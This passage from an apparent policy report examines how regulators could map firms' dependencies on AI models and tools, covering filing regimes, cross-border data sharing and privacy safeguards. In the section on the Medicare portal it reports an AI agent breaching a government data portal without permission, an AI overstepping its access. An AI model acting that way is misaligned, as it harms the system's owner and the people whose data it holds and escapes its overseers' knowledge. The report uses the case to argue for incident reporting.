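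An agency also needs clear authority from Congress. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. A regulator that stretched the 1962 act to cover every tool an agent calls might spend years building a database and then lose it in court. Even with clear authority, an agency must justify its choices, as the ruling against the Consolidated Audit Trail's funding model showed. Most agencies also need the White House budget office's approval to ask ten or more people the same questions, and must renew that approval at least every three years.

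In Europe the main obstacle is proportionality, the principle that a measure may go no further than its purpose requires. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's phone calls for up to two years. The court found the law too intrusive even though it did not cover what people said, just who called whom and when. A central database of every call an agent makes for a private person would look uncomfortably similar. Recording links between companies is much less of a problem because it reveals much less about anyone's private life.

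These objections are strong against a database of every interaction. They are much weaker against a requirement to report a few facts about each link, which the supervisor would keep confidential and a firm could contest in court before handing over. Most countries would still need a new law to apply that requirement to V and the tool's operator.

### China's filing system

China requires some AI companies to file with the government before or soon after they launch a product. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launch. They must state the algorithm's type and use, submit a self-assessment, and report any later changes. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended filing to companies that supply the technology behind services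 that generate or alter images, sound and text. These suppliers must therefore report directly to the regulator, a duty that Western financial law mostly does not impose.

The rules for generative AI come closest to producing a dependency map. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must file its model and pass a security assessment. A company whose app calls someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration, and the app must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps.

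If V sold its agent in China, its entry could therefore show the link from V to M1, and V would have to tell its users about that link too. But the system exists mainly to control what the public sees. It leaves out AI that a company uses only internally, so the insurer's claims agent would probably not be in it. A filing number also doesn't show which snapshot was running on a given day. Other countries could adopt the filing number without the security assessment or the censorship. If each provider registered its model once, every firm that relied on that model could enter the same short code.

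### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia already had reporting laws, but they put the duty on the victim. An organisation that suspects a serious leak of personal data has 30 days to assess it and must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. A victim can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and neither law appears to require the company whose agent broke in to tell anyone.

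California's law might not have helped either, since an intrusion with minor effects is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. By November the Australian government was planning tougher rules for AI. To prevent another three-month silence, these would need to require a company to tell the system's owner and a national contact point within a few days of learning that its agent had entered somebody else's system without permission. This duty would be a small burden, because most companies would never have to report anything. It should cover whoever runs the agent, whether or not they also developed the model.

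### Who can be compelled, for what and by whom

| Who | What they must provide | To whom | Standing duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firm | Register of technology contracts, planned critical contracts, major incidents | National financial authority | Yes |
| EU critical third-party provider | Documents, including on its subcontractors, and access for inspections | European supervisory authorities | No, on request |
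| Provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Database entry; logs | EU database; national authority | Entry yes, logs on request; for stand-alone systems from December 2027 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model in the EU | Technical documents | AI Office | No, on request |
| UK bank or insurer | Register and notices of material arrangements, serious incidents | PRA and FCA | Yes, from March 2027 |
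| UK critical third party | Self-assessment; other information | Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Self-assessment yes, the rest on request |
| Other supplier to a UK financial firm | Information relevant to a serious threat to stability | PRA | No, on request |
| US financial company | Data on its activities | Office of Financial Research | By rule or subpoena |
| US bank | Notice of service contracts | Its federal regulator | Yes |
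| US bank's service company | Access for examinations | The bank's federal regulator | No, on request |
| Large AI developer in California or New York | Safety incidents | State office | Yes; New York from January 2027 |
| Provider of certain public AI services in China | Filing on the algorithm or model | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes |
| Small supplier's supplier in the EU, UK or US | Usually nothing | Nobody | No |

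## How could maps from different countries be combined?

Companies often buy AI from abroad, but the laws that could make them report it mostly apply within one country. Suppose the bank and the insurer from the earlier example are in Spain, V and the retailer are in Singapore, and M1's provider and the operator of the repair-estimate tool are in the US. Each country has its own map, based on companies' reports of what they rely on.

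| Country | Links on its map | Firms it can trace to M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Bank → M1; insurer → repair-estimate tool | Bank |
| Singapore | Retailer → V → M1 | Retailer |
| US | Repair-estimate tool → M1 | None of the three |

All three maps are accurate, but no authority can see that the three firms share a dependency. Combining the maps would reveal this and also show that the insurer depends on M1, which no country could have traced on its own.

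### Three options for derivatives

Derivatives regulators had this problem by 2014. There were 22 trade repositories open or planned in 11 jurisdictions, and reporting deadlines ranged from the same day to 30 days after the trade. The Financial Stability Board's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), a draft for consultation, compared three ways to combine the data:

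- A central database would hold copies of the trades from every repository.
- A central index would record which repository held which trades, and fetch the data when an authority asked.
- With local collection, each authority would request raw data from foreign repositories and combine the data itself.

A central database or index could also remove duplicates, such as when a Japanese bank and an American bank each report the same swap in their own country. Without a shared trade identifier, an analyst has to guess from the parties, terms and times which reports describe the same trade.

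Privacy rules can make it impossible even to guess which records are duplicates. The trade identifier is based on a company's code, so a repository that removes all identities has to remove the identifier too. Duplicates are also impossible to find if the repository sends only totals. A compromise is to replace each company's name with a code that means nothing to outsiders, but every repository has to use the same code for the same company. If one labels a bank 1234 and another labels it ABCD, the bank will look like two banks.

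The Financial Stability Board's final study, published in September, called the central database and the central index "highly preferable" to local collection, which was the only option then available. It also said that work on a central system should not wait for common identifiers. But when the board announced the study, it postponed further work on technology and costs until it had made progress on identifiers and the law.

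### The indemnity clause

One legal obstacle was a mistake in the US Dodd-Frank Act. It required any authority that wanted data directly from a US repository to promise in writing to cover the repository's and the US regulators' expenses if anyone sued over the data. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC wants change in Dodd Frank* (2012), an SEC official told Congress in March 2012 that most foreign governments had no legal power to promise this. The SEC wanted Congress to remove the requirement.

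Congress repealed the indemnification clause in December 2015, as part of a law on funding roads. O'Malia, who had left the CFTC to run the derivatives industry's trade association, called the repeal important but largely unnoticed in *SDR Indemnification Removal* (2015). The CFTC then had to change its own rules, which it did in June 2018, nearly eight years after Dodd-Frank. The clause had particularly affected Canada, because its regulators relied entirely on repositories in the US.

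### Hidden names

Other countries' privacy and secrecy laws prevented banks from naming some of their clients. The Financial Stability Board's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) found that Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the CFTC allowed firms to hide, or "mask", a client's identity in some reports. Masked trades were usually 5% or less of the total, but at one repository they made up 11% of open equity derivatives by notional amount.

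Masking even a small share of trades can cause errors when countries combine their data. One firm masked its Austrian, French and Luxembourg clients in reports to five authorities, but named them in reports to EU repositories. Anyone who combined the reports could count each client twice.

The official figures may also have been too low. EU authorities reported no masking, because EU rules forbid it. Yet firms told the board that they masked some trades reportable in the EU, citing legal barriers in 54 jurisdictions. The board asked firms about such discrepancies but learned little.

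Removing a legal barrier didn't always fix the old records. Korea said privacy law made it impossible to restore the names, and other countries said firms would have to resubmit the trades or ask clients who had no reason to agree.

Few foreign authorities saw the data, even where the law allowed it. The EU required a country with its own repositories to sign an international agreement before its authorities could read EU data directly, and no country tried. The EU later dropped that requirement. In the UK, under *Registration and Supervision of Trade Repositories*, the Treasury must decide that another country's legal framework meets a list of conditions before that country's authorities can see UK data.

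### Common codes and definitions

The 2014 study led to two standards besides the trade identifier. The unique product identifier is a 12-character code for a type of derivative. For the earlier swap between the French bank and the Dutch manufacturer, the code would show that one side pays a fixed rate in euros and the other pays a floating rate, and which floating rate it is. It would not show the amount or the end date. The critical data elements are common definitions and formats for other important fields, such as the amount and the value.

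Agreeing on common definitions for swap records took years because countries had already written different ones into their rules. "Quantity" could mean the number of contracts or their value. When a swap went to a clearing house, some countries wanted firms to amend the original record, while others wanted them to end it and start new ones. Two countries could therefore have different numbers of records for the same swap even if neither had made a mistake.

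Global bodies published guidance on the product identifier in 2017 and on the data elements in 2018. Each country then had to change its rules and give firms time to rebuild their software. The US began requiring the product identifier in January 2024, more than nine years after the study. According to A-Team Insight's *Firms in the US prepare to meet compliance date for UPI*, the EU, UK, Australia and Singapore were to follow that year and Japan in April 2025.

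There still doesn't appear to be a central database or index for the world's derivatives. According to Finadium, by 2019 authorities were increasingly combining data from several repositories themselves, the option least favored in the study. For WatersTechnology's *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all*, a journalist asked eight people whether there could ever be a single global repository, and the consensus was that there was no chance.

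The same obstacles have slowed newer projects. In July 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025) published a plan for a task force on data about hedge funds and other financial firms that aren't banks. The task force would explore, among other things, whether and how authorities could share information to reduce serious threats to financial stability. It missed a mid-2026 deadline for its report on hedge funds' leveraged bets on government bonds, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026). Inconsistent definitions and limits on sharing data across borders had slowed the work, and a consultation expected soon would probably run into 2027.

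### What has worked on a smaller scale

Authorities have managed to share data about the world's largest banks. In March 2013 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, opened the International Data Hub. It began by collecting each bank's 50 largest exposures every week and its total claims on different sectors and countries every quarter. Authorities from ten jurisdictions had joined by early 2014.

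Each bank reports to its home authority, which passes the data to the hub in a common format. This avoids many legal problems, because authorities can often share confidential data with each other when a private repository can't. A country gets confidential data only if it supplies its own. The hub sends out standard reports, and an authority that wants more needs the written consent of the authorities that supplied the data. Running the hub is also much easier than running a global trade repository would be, since the hub covers only a few dozen banks.

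The EU and the UK have a narrower agreement on critical technology suppliers. On 14 January 2026 the three European supervisory authorities signed a memorandum with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. They agreed to coordinate oversight and share information, including during power cuts and cyber-attacks, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026). The European authorities first had to confirm that the UK's confidentiality rules were equivalent to the EU's, according to the EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

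The memorandum would help if a cloud company failed in both markets. It wouldn't reveal that a Spanish bank and a British insurer both rely on M1, because it covers the oversight of designated suppliers, and neither side had designated a dedicated model developer by early December 2026. The announcements also don't mention combining the two sides' registers of contracts.

### The three options for AI

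All three options would need common codes for companies and models. The LEI already covers companies, but models would need a new one. Regulators would have to decide how specific the model code should be, as with the product identifier. It should identify the snapshot, such as M1-b, with a separate field for the product.

Such codes would let two countries agree that an agent runs on M1-b without agreeing on what counts as AI. The Financial Stability Board found that some authorities use the definition in the EU's AI Act or one from the OECD, others have their own, and a few have none.

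| | Central database | Central index | Local collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries must standardise | Codes, and the fields for each link | Codes, fields, and a format for queries and answers | Codes; each authority can convert the other fields |
| Who removes duplicates | The database's operator, when data arrive | The index's operator, for each query | Each authority, so their results may differ |
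| How to find everyone who relies on M1 | One search | A query for each step in the chain | Requests to every country for each step |
| If the US stays out | Nobody can trace the insurer to M1 | The same, and the index should mark US data as missing | The same, unless Spain makes its own agreement with the US |

An index lets each country keep its data at home, but following a chain takes several rounds of queries. The first query, for M1, would return the bank, V and the repair-estimate tool. A second, for companies that rely on V and the tool, would return the retailer and the insurer. This takes seconds if the countries' systems respond automatically, but could take weeks if officials have to approve each query. Computing on encrypted data might let countries match their records without revealing names.

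Local collection needs no central body, but the number of agreements grows quickly as more countries join. If 24 countries each sign an agreement with every other, they need 276 agreements (24 × 23 ÷ 2).

### Counting each firm once

Suppose V has 200 customers, 150 in Singapore and 50 in Spain. Singapore counts all 200 as relying on M1, because V reports them. Spain counts the bank and V's 50 Spanish retailers, for a total of 51. Adding the two counts gives 251 firms, but the true number is 201 because both counts include the 50 retailers.

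A central database can fix this by keeping one entry for each pair of codes, such as one retailer's deployment and V's agent. If the countries will share only totals, they can agree that each counts only its own registered firms. Singapore then reports 150 and Spain 51, for a total of 201.

This rule suits dependencies better than derivatives. A swap has two parties, often in different countries, but a dependency runs one way, so it can be assigned to the country of the firm that relies on the other. For the rule to work, either Singapore must still tell Spain that V's agent runs on M1, or V must publish it. Countries following the rule would also count a bank with subsidiaries in five countries five times, unless they agree to count each group once, in the country of its head office.

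### If a country stays out

A map that excluded the US, home to several of the largest model providers, would still show that the bank and V rely on M1, because the duty to report falls on whoever uses the model. It would miss only the link from the repair-estimate tool to M1. A country with many intermediaries can therefore matter more for tracing chains than one with the biggest model developers.

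The other countries would also lack official records of when M1's provider changed the snapshot behind each name. They could require any model that their banks and insurers use to have a code and a dated public history, wherever its provider is based. Providers that wanted those customers would have a reason to comply. The requirement would be harder to enforce for a model inside another company's tool.

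The US might see little reason to join, because it could ask M1's provider for a customer list and learn about the bank, V and the tool's operator without other countries' help. But it would still need Spain's map to find the insurer and Singapore's to find V's customers. The data hub's rule that a country must supply data to receive it would give the US some incentive to take part.

The hub is probably the best template to start with. National authorities could send it data on the links between their largest financial firms and perhaps 20 major model and cloud providers, along with any intermediaries they know about. V's data might need a separate agreement, because the authority that collects it may not be a financial regulator and may not be allowed to share it with one.

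Countries could also handle a known fault without combining their maps. Suppose the US authority learns that M1-b misreads decimal commas. It searches its own map, finds the repair-estimate tool, and sends other countries an alert that names M1-b and the tool. Spain can then warn the bank and the insurer. Singapore finds V, warns V's local customers, and adds V's agent to the alert so that Spain can search again and find its 50 retailers. The alert needs to contain only the names of products and the dates of the fault, so no country has to reveal which firms use the products.

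## What harm could the map do to security, trade secrets and privacy?

The maps contain thousands of customer lists, which authorities would search before sending an alert about a faulty product, though the alert itself needs to name only the product. A thief who copied a map would know which companies many others rely on and who buys what from whom. If the map also held records of individual calls, it could reveal a good deal about people's private lives.

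### A list of targets

Suppose 500 insurers use the repair-estimate tool and the company that runs it has ten employees. Someone who wanted to disrupt car insurance would do better to break into that company than into M1's provider, which has a large security team. With a stolen map, the attacker could find the tool by sorting suppliers by the number of firms that depend on them and skipping the well-defended ones. If the map also recorded which firms have no fallback, as a supervisor would want, the attacker would know where an outage would do the most damage.

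People usually reply that attackers can find such companies anyway. In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update. The hackers had little need for a regulator's database to choose their target, because SolarWinds listed many of its best-known customers on its website until after the attack.

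Software vendors and security specialists have had the same argument about publishing software bills of materials (SBOMs). Vendors worry that a public list of components tells attackers which old flaws to try. The US Commerce Department replied in 2021 that attackers don't need the list, and the Log4j attacks that December supported this. While firms searched their systems for the Log4j library, attackers sent malicious text to every server they could reach. But an attacker targeting one company has to probe its systems to learn what it runs, and may be detected doing so. An SBOM would make much of that probing unnecessary, so it makes sense to give SBOMs to customers and authorities without publishing them.

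A dependency map is more sensitive than an SBOM because it also shows which firms use each product. The argument that attackers can find targets without a map is weakest for obscure suppliers, such as the tool's operator, and these are the suppliers a map is most useful for finding.

### The EDGAR breach

US companies file their financial reports through an SEC system called EDGAR. They can send a test filing to check that the system will accept the real one, and some companies put their actual, unpublished earnings in the test. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied test filings and passed them to traders. It says the traders bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October that year and made at least $4.1 million.

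The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but didn't discover the trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Its chairman first said he believed the hackers had not reached any personal data. Within two weeks, the agency found the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people in one of the files.

The traders could not have found those earnings anywhere else, so the breach is evidence that a regulator's database can hold secrets worth stealing. The SEC also did not need the real figures, because a test filing works just as well with invented numbers. The theft of a dependency map might be even harder to notice, since it would leave no suspicious trades. Attackers may also be getting better tools. In April 2026, advanced AI models raised cybersecurity concerns at the SEC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, according to PLANSPONSOR.

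Despite these risks, it is worth finding out that 500 insurers depend on a company with ten employees. The regulator can use the map before an attacker does, by telling the company how much depends on it and checking its security. But the regulator should store the data on fallbacks separately and assume that someone will eventually steal the rest.

### Suppliers, volumes and methods

The insurer's merged report for March has seven links with a number of calls on each, and nothing about any claim. A rival could still learn a lot from it:

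- The agent checked the policy database 2,000 times, so it probably handled 2,000 claims.
- It called the payment software 1,200 times, so it probably paid about 60% of them.
- It called M2 10,000 times, or five times per claim, which is enough for a rough estimate of the insurer's AI costs.

The call counts are therefore more sensitive than the links. If the rival saw a new report every month, it could tell when the insurer became stricter about paying claims. A full trace would reveal even more, because the order of the calls shows how the insurer assesses a claim.

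Suppliers also worry about revealing their costs and customers. The tool's operator might charge €5 for an estimate that costs it a few cents in calls to M1. If its customers found out, they might demand a lower price or build their own tool. If M1's provider saw the operator's customer list, it could offer the same service to the insurers directly.

In both the EU and the US, trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the operator could not use this law to avoid reporting, because the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive leaves in place any duty to disclose information to authorities. Once the operator has reported the information, rules on supervisors protect it. The EU's DORA binds them to professional secrecy, and a US federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without permission can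 go to prison for up to a year.

Companies also fear that journalists or competitors will obtain the data through freedom of information requests. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year, which is similar to asking how many calls each tool receives. In 2019 the Supreme Court let the department withhold the figures because shops normally kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. A regulator that collects data on agents should therefore promise confidentiality in writing from the start. The promise wouldn't cover anything the supplier publishes itself, such as a list of subprocessors.

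Confidentiality can also make a warning less useful. If a supervisor tells the insurer that its repair tool ran on M1-b, the supervisor reveals the operator's supplier. The supervisor could instead tell the insurer only to recheck every repair estimate from 4 to 7 March. The insurer could then correct the payments, but it wouldn't know that it relies on M1, so it couldn't plan for the next failure.

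### What calls reveal without their contents

A private person's agent might leave these records in one week:

| Time | Caller | Service called |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:10 | P-7731 | Fertility clinic's booking agent |
| Monday, 08:14 | P-7731 | Employer's leave-request tool |
| Tuesday, 21:30 | P-7731 | Divorce lawyer's enquiry agent |
| Thursday, 07:55 | P-7731 | Pharmacy |

The records contain no names, questions or answers. But P-7731 stands for one person, so each new call adds to what the records reveal about her. A colleague who remembered when she asked for leave could identify her and then read the rest of her records. This takes little knowledge. In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, without names, and found that knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people.

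The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, including through a code. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a temporary internet address is personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to learn the user's name. A regulator that could ask a vendor which person the code P-7731 stands for would be in much the same position.

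Three GDPR principles would apply to any personal data in a map. An organisation must collect the data for a specific purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. It may collect only what the purpose requires. Once the purpose no longer requires the data, the organisation must delete it or make it impossible to identify anyone from it. The table applies these rules to one call by the insurer's agent, assuming the data is collected to find firms exposed to a faulty model or tool. The GDPR sets no storage periods, so those in the table are suggestions.

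| Field | Sample entry | Needed for the purpose? | Who keeps it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's LEI and deployment code | Claims agent | Yes | Regulator, five years |
| Tool and its operator's LEI | Repair-estimate tool | Yes | Regulator, five years |
| Time of call | 14 March, 09:41:07 | Only the date | Regulator keeps the date; insurer keeps the exact time for six months |
| Copy of the agent | Claims-agent:0031 | No | Insurer, six months |
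| Employee in charge | E-204 | No | Insurer, six months |
| Trace code for the claim | 4bf9… | No, only to investigate this claim | Insurer, six months |
| Customer's own agent | P-7731 | No | Insurer, until it settles the claim |
| Contents | Photos and a price | No | Insurer, in its ordinary claims file |

The regulator needs only the first two fields and a date. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so these are personal data only if the firm is one self-employed person. The purpose rule would also make it harder for the police or the tax office to start using the map, though a later law could allow them to.

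### How the CAT lost its customers' names

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of share and options orders, included every investor's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. The SEC later cut this back in three steps, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026):

- **March 2020:** Brokers could stop reporting Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. They still reported names, addresses and birth years.
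- **February 2025:** Brokers could leave those out too for people with a Social Security or taxpayer number.
- **January 2026:** The SEC removed names and addresses for all customers, including foreigners and companies. It also told the CAT's operator to delete the old ones or block regulators' access to them.

Regulators can still follow each customer through a code that the CAT attaches to all the customer's orders at every broker. To create the code, the broker turns the customer's Social Security number into a hash and sends the hash to a separate part of the system, which converts it into the code. The broker never sees the code.

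The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, found a weakness in the first stage. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a thief who stole the hashes could hash every number and look for matches, which takes one modern graphics card about a second. The SEC replied that the system keeps the hashes in an isolated database that few staff can access. The system also has to keep them, because otherwise a returning customer would get a new code each time. Codes for people's agents could avoid this weakness by being random, so nobody could calculate the owner's identity from the code, but the registry would still have to guard its list of owners.

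SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, told the SEC that its members worried that the code might itself be personal information. A regulator that links a code to a person can follow all of that person's trades, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

Removing customers' names from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has slowed investigations. Regulators now have to ask a broker who a customer is, and the broker has ten business days to answer the standard electronic request, according to the SEC's April consultation (Federal Register, 2026). The SEC accepts that the delay can be considerable but says it generally doesn't obstruct investigations. Foreign customers are harder to follow, because someone with two government identity numbers may get two codes. Legal entity identifiers can replace few of the missing names, because fewer than 38,000 of the 4.2 million US companies and other organisations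 in the CAT have one.

Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further. It had earlier argued that without customers' names the SEC would be slower to catch lawbreakers, and that criminals could steal the same details from banks and brokers anyway. But each broker holds only its own customers' details, while one break-in at the CAT could have exposed everyone's.

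### The civil-liberties case

In May 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting a legal challenge to the CAT's funding. The brief's privacy argument relies on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police should have had a warrant when they obtained 12,898 records of a suspect's location over 127 days from phone companies. Cato argues that the CAT's records are far more extensive, and that regulators search them without suspecting anyone. In 2019 a CAT official told Congress that staff often could not give a reason for a search in advance, because they didn't yet know what they were looking for.

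The SEC (2024) had already answered this argument in another case, saying that investors voluntarily give their information to brokers, so combining it doesn't raise a Fourth Amendment issue. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Cato replies that investors don't give their information voluntarily when the government orders brokers to collect it and hand it over every day.

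Cato also invokes the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from self-incrimination. Courts make an exception for records that the law requires businesses to keep. Cato says this exception covers only the kinds of records a business customarily keeps, while the CAT makes brokers create new ones. If courts agreed, a duty to report on agents would be legally safer using records that firms already have.

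Cotton, Hagerty and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, argue that only Congress can approve a database that takes in nearly 800 billion records a day. They add that hackers have already stolen confidential data from the SEC, and they quote warnings from the American Civil Liberties Union and eight state attorneys general, so the opposition comes from both sides of politics. But those warnings date from 2019 and 2023, before the SEC removed the names. Cato's claim that regulators can search at least six years of trading was also out of date, because the SEC had already allowed the CAT to delete data more than three years old.

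The SEC's November 2026 proposal would take the CAT away from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it. Cato had to argue that data collection by these private bodies counts as government action, which would be beyond dispute if the SEC ran the database itself.

Cato's strongest point relevant to a map of agents concerns *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the best precedent for collecting reports without suspicion of wrongdoing. The court rejected the banks' objections to reporting large domestic transactions, but it never decided whether the reports violated customers' privacy, because the customers had no standing to sue. The decision therefore supports requiring a bank to report its own AI suppliers much more strongly than it supports requiring the bank to report what each customer's agent does.

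### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it would work | What a supervisor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating pseudonyms | A private person's agent gets a new code every day | The ability to follow one agent for longer than a day |
| Links without contents | The map shows that the insurer called the tool, but not the photos or the price | Any sign of the misplaced decimal comma |
| Data left with firms | The regulator holds the links and asks the firm for individual calls | Days of waiting, and any records the firm has deleted or altered |
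| Tiered access | Most staff see only codes; a few can look up names, and the system logs each search | Time, while someone approves the search |

Only the codes for private people's agents should rotate, because the map couldn't be used to track V's agent if its code changed every day. Rotation also doesn't hide someone whose agent calls the same unusual set of services every morning. Tiered access protects people from curious staff, but may not stop someone like the EDGAR hacker, who got around the login controls. Leaving data with firms protects better against that kind of break-in. Requesting the data from firms causes a delay, but the SEC has asked whether to automate requests to brokers, which could reduce it.

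A regulator may also want to publish how many firms rely on each model, but exact totals can expose a single firm. If one table shows that 201 firms rely on M1 and another shows that 200 firms other than banks do, anyone who knows that the survey covered only one bank can infer that the bank relies on M1. The regulator can prevent this by adding random noise to each total. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing any one firm can change the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

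With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and suitable noise keeps the published total within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. This error hardly matters for M1, whose 201 firms might appear as 198 or 205, but it makes the figure useless for a supplier with three customers, which might appear to have nine. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. After twelve monthly tables, ε is 6 and the factor is about 400.

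Authorities can also calculate a total without showing each other their figures. Suppose 51 firms in Spain, 150 in Singapore and 320 in the US rely on M1, and the three authorities want only the sum. They can use a simple form of computing on encrypted data called secret sharing, in which they keep only the last three digits of every result:

1. Each authority splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that they add up to its figure. Spain picks 417 and 902, then chooses 732, because the three add up to 2,051, which becomes 51.
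2. Each authority keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each authority adds up the shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three results to get the total.

| Figure from | Share held by Spain | Share held by Singapore | Share held by the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (51) | 417 | 902 | 732 |
| Singapore (150) | 288 | 645 | 217 |
| US (320) | 705 | 93 | 522 |
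| Announced result | 410 | 640 | 471 |

The results add up to 1,521, which becomes 521, the correct total. Singapore has seen only one of Spain's shares, 902, and that number would have been just as likely if Spain's figure had been 5 or 500. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses a similar method to measure pay gaps across employers without seeing any employer's payroll.

Secret sharing can't stop two authorities from combining their figures to work out the third's. Spain and Singapore could subtract theirs from 521 and learn that the US has 320. Secret sharing also can't detect a false figure, and with no records to inspect, nobody could find errors like those that took years to remove from derivatives reports. The total doesn't show which 521 firms to warn, so each authority would have to search its own map to find them.
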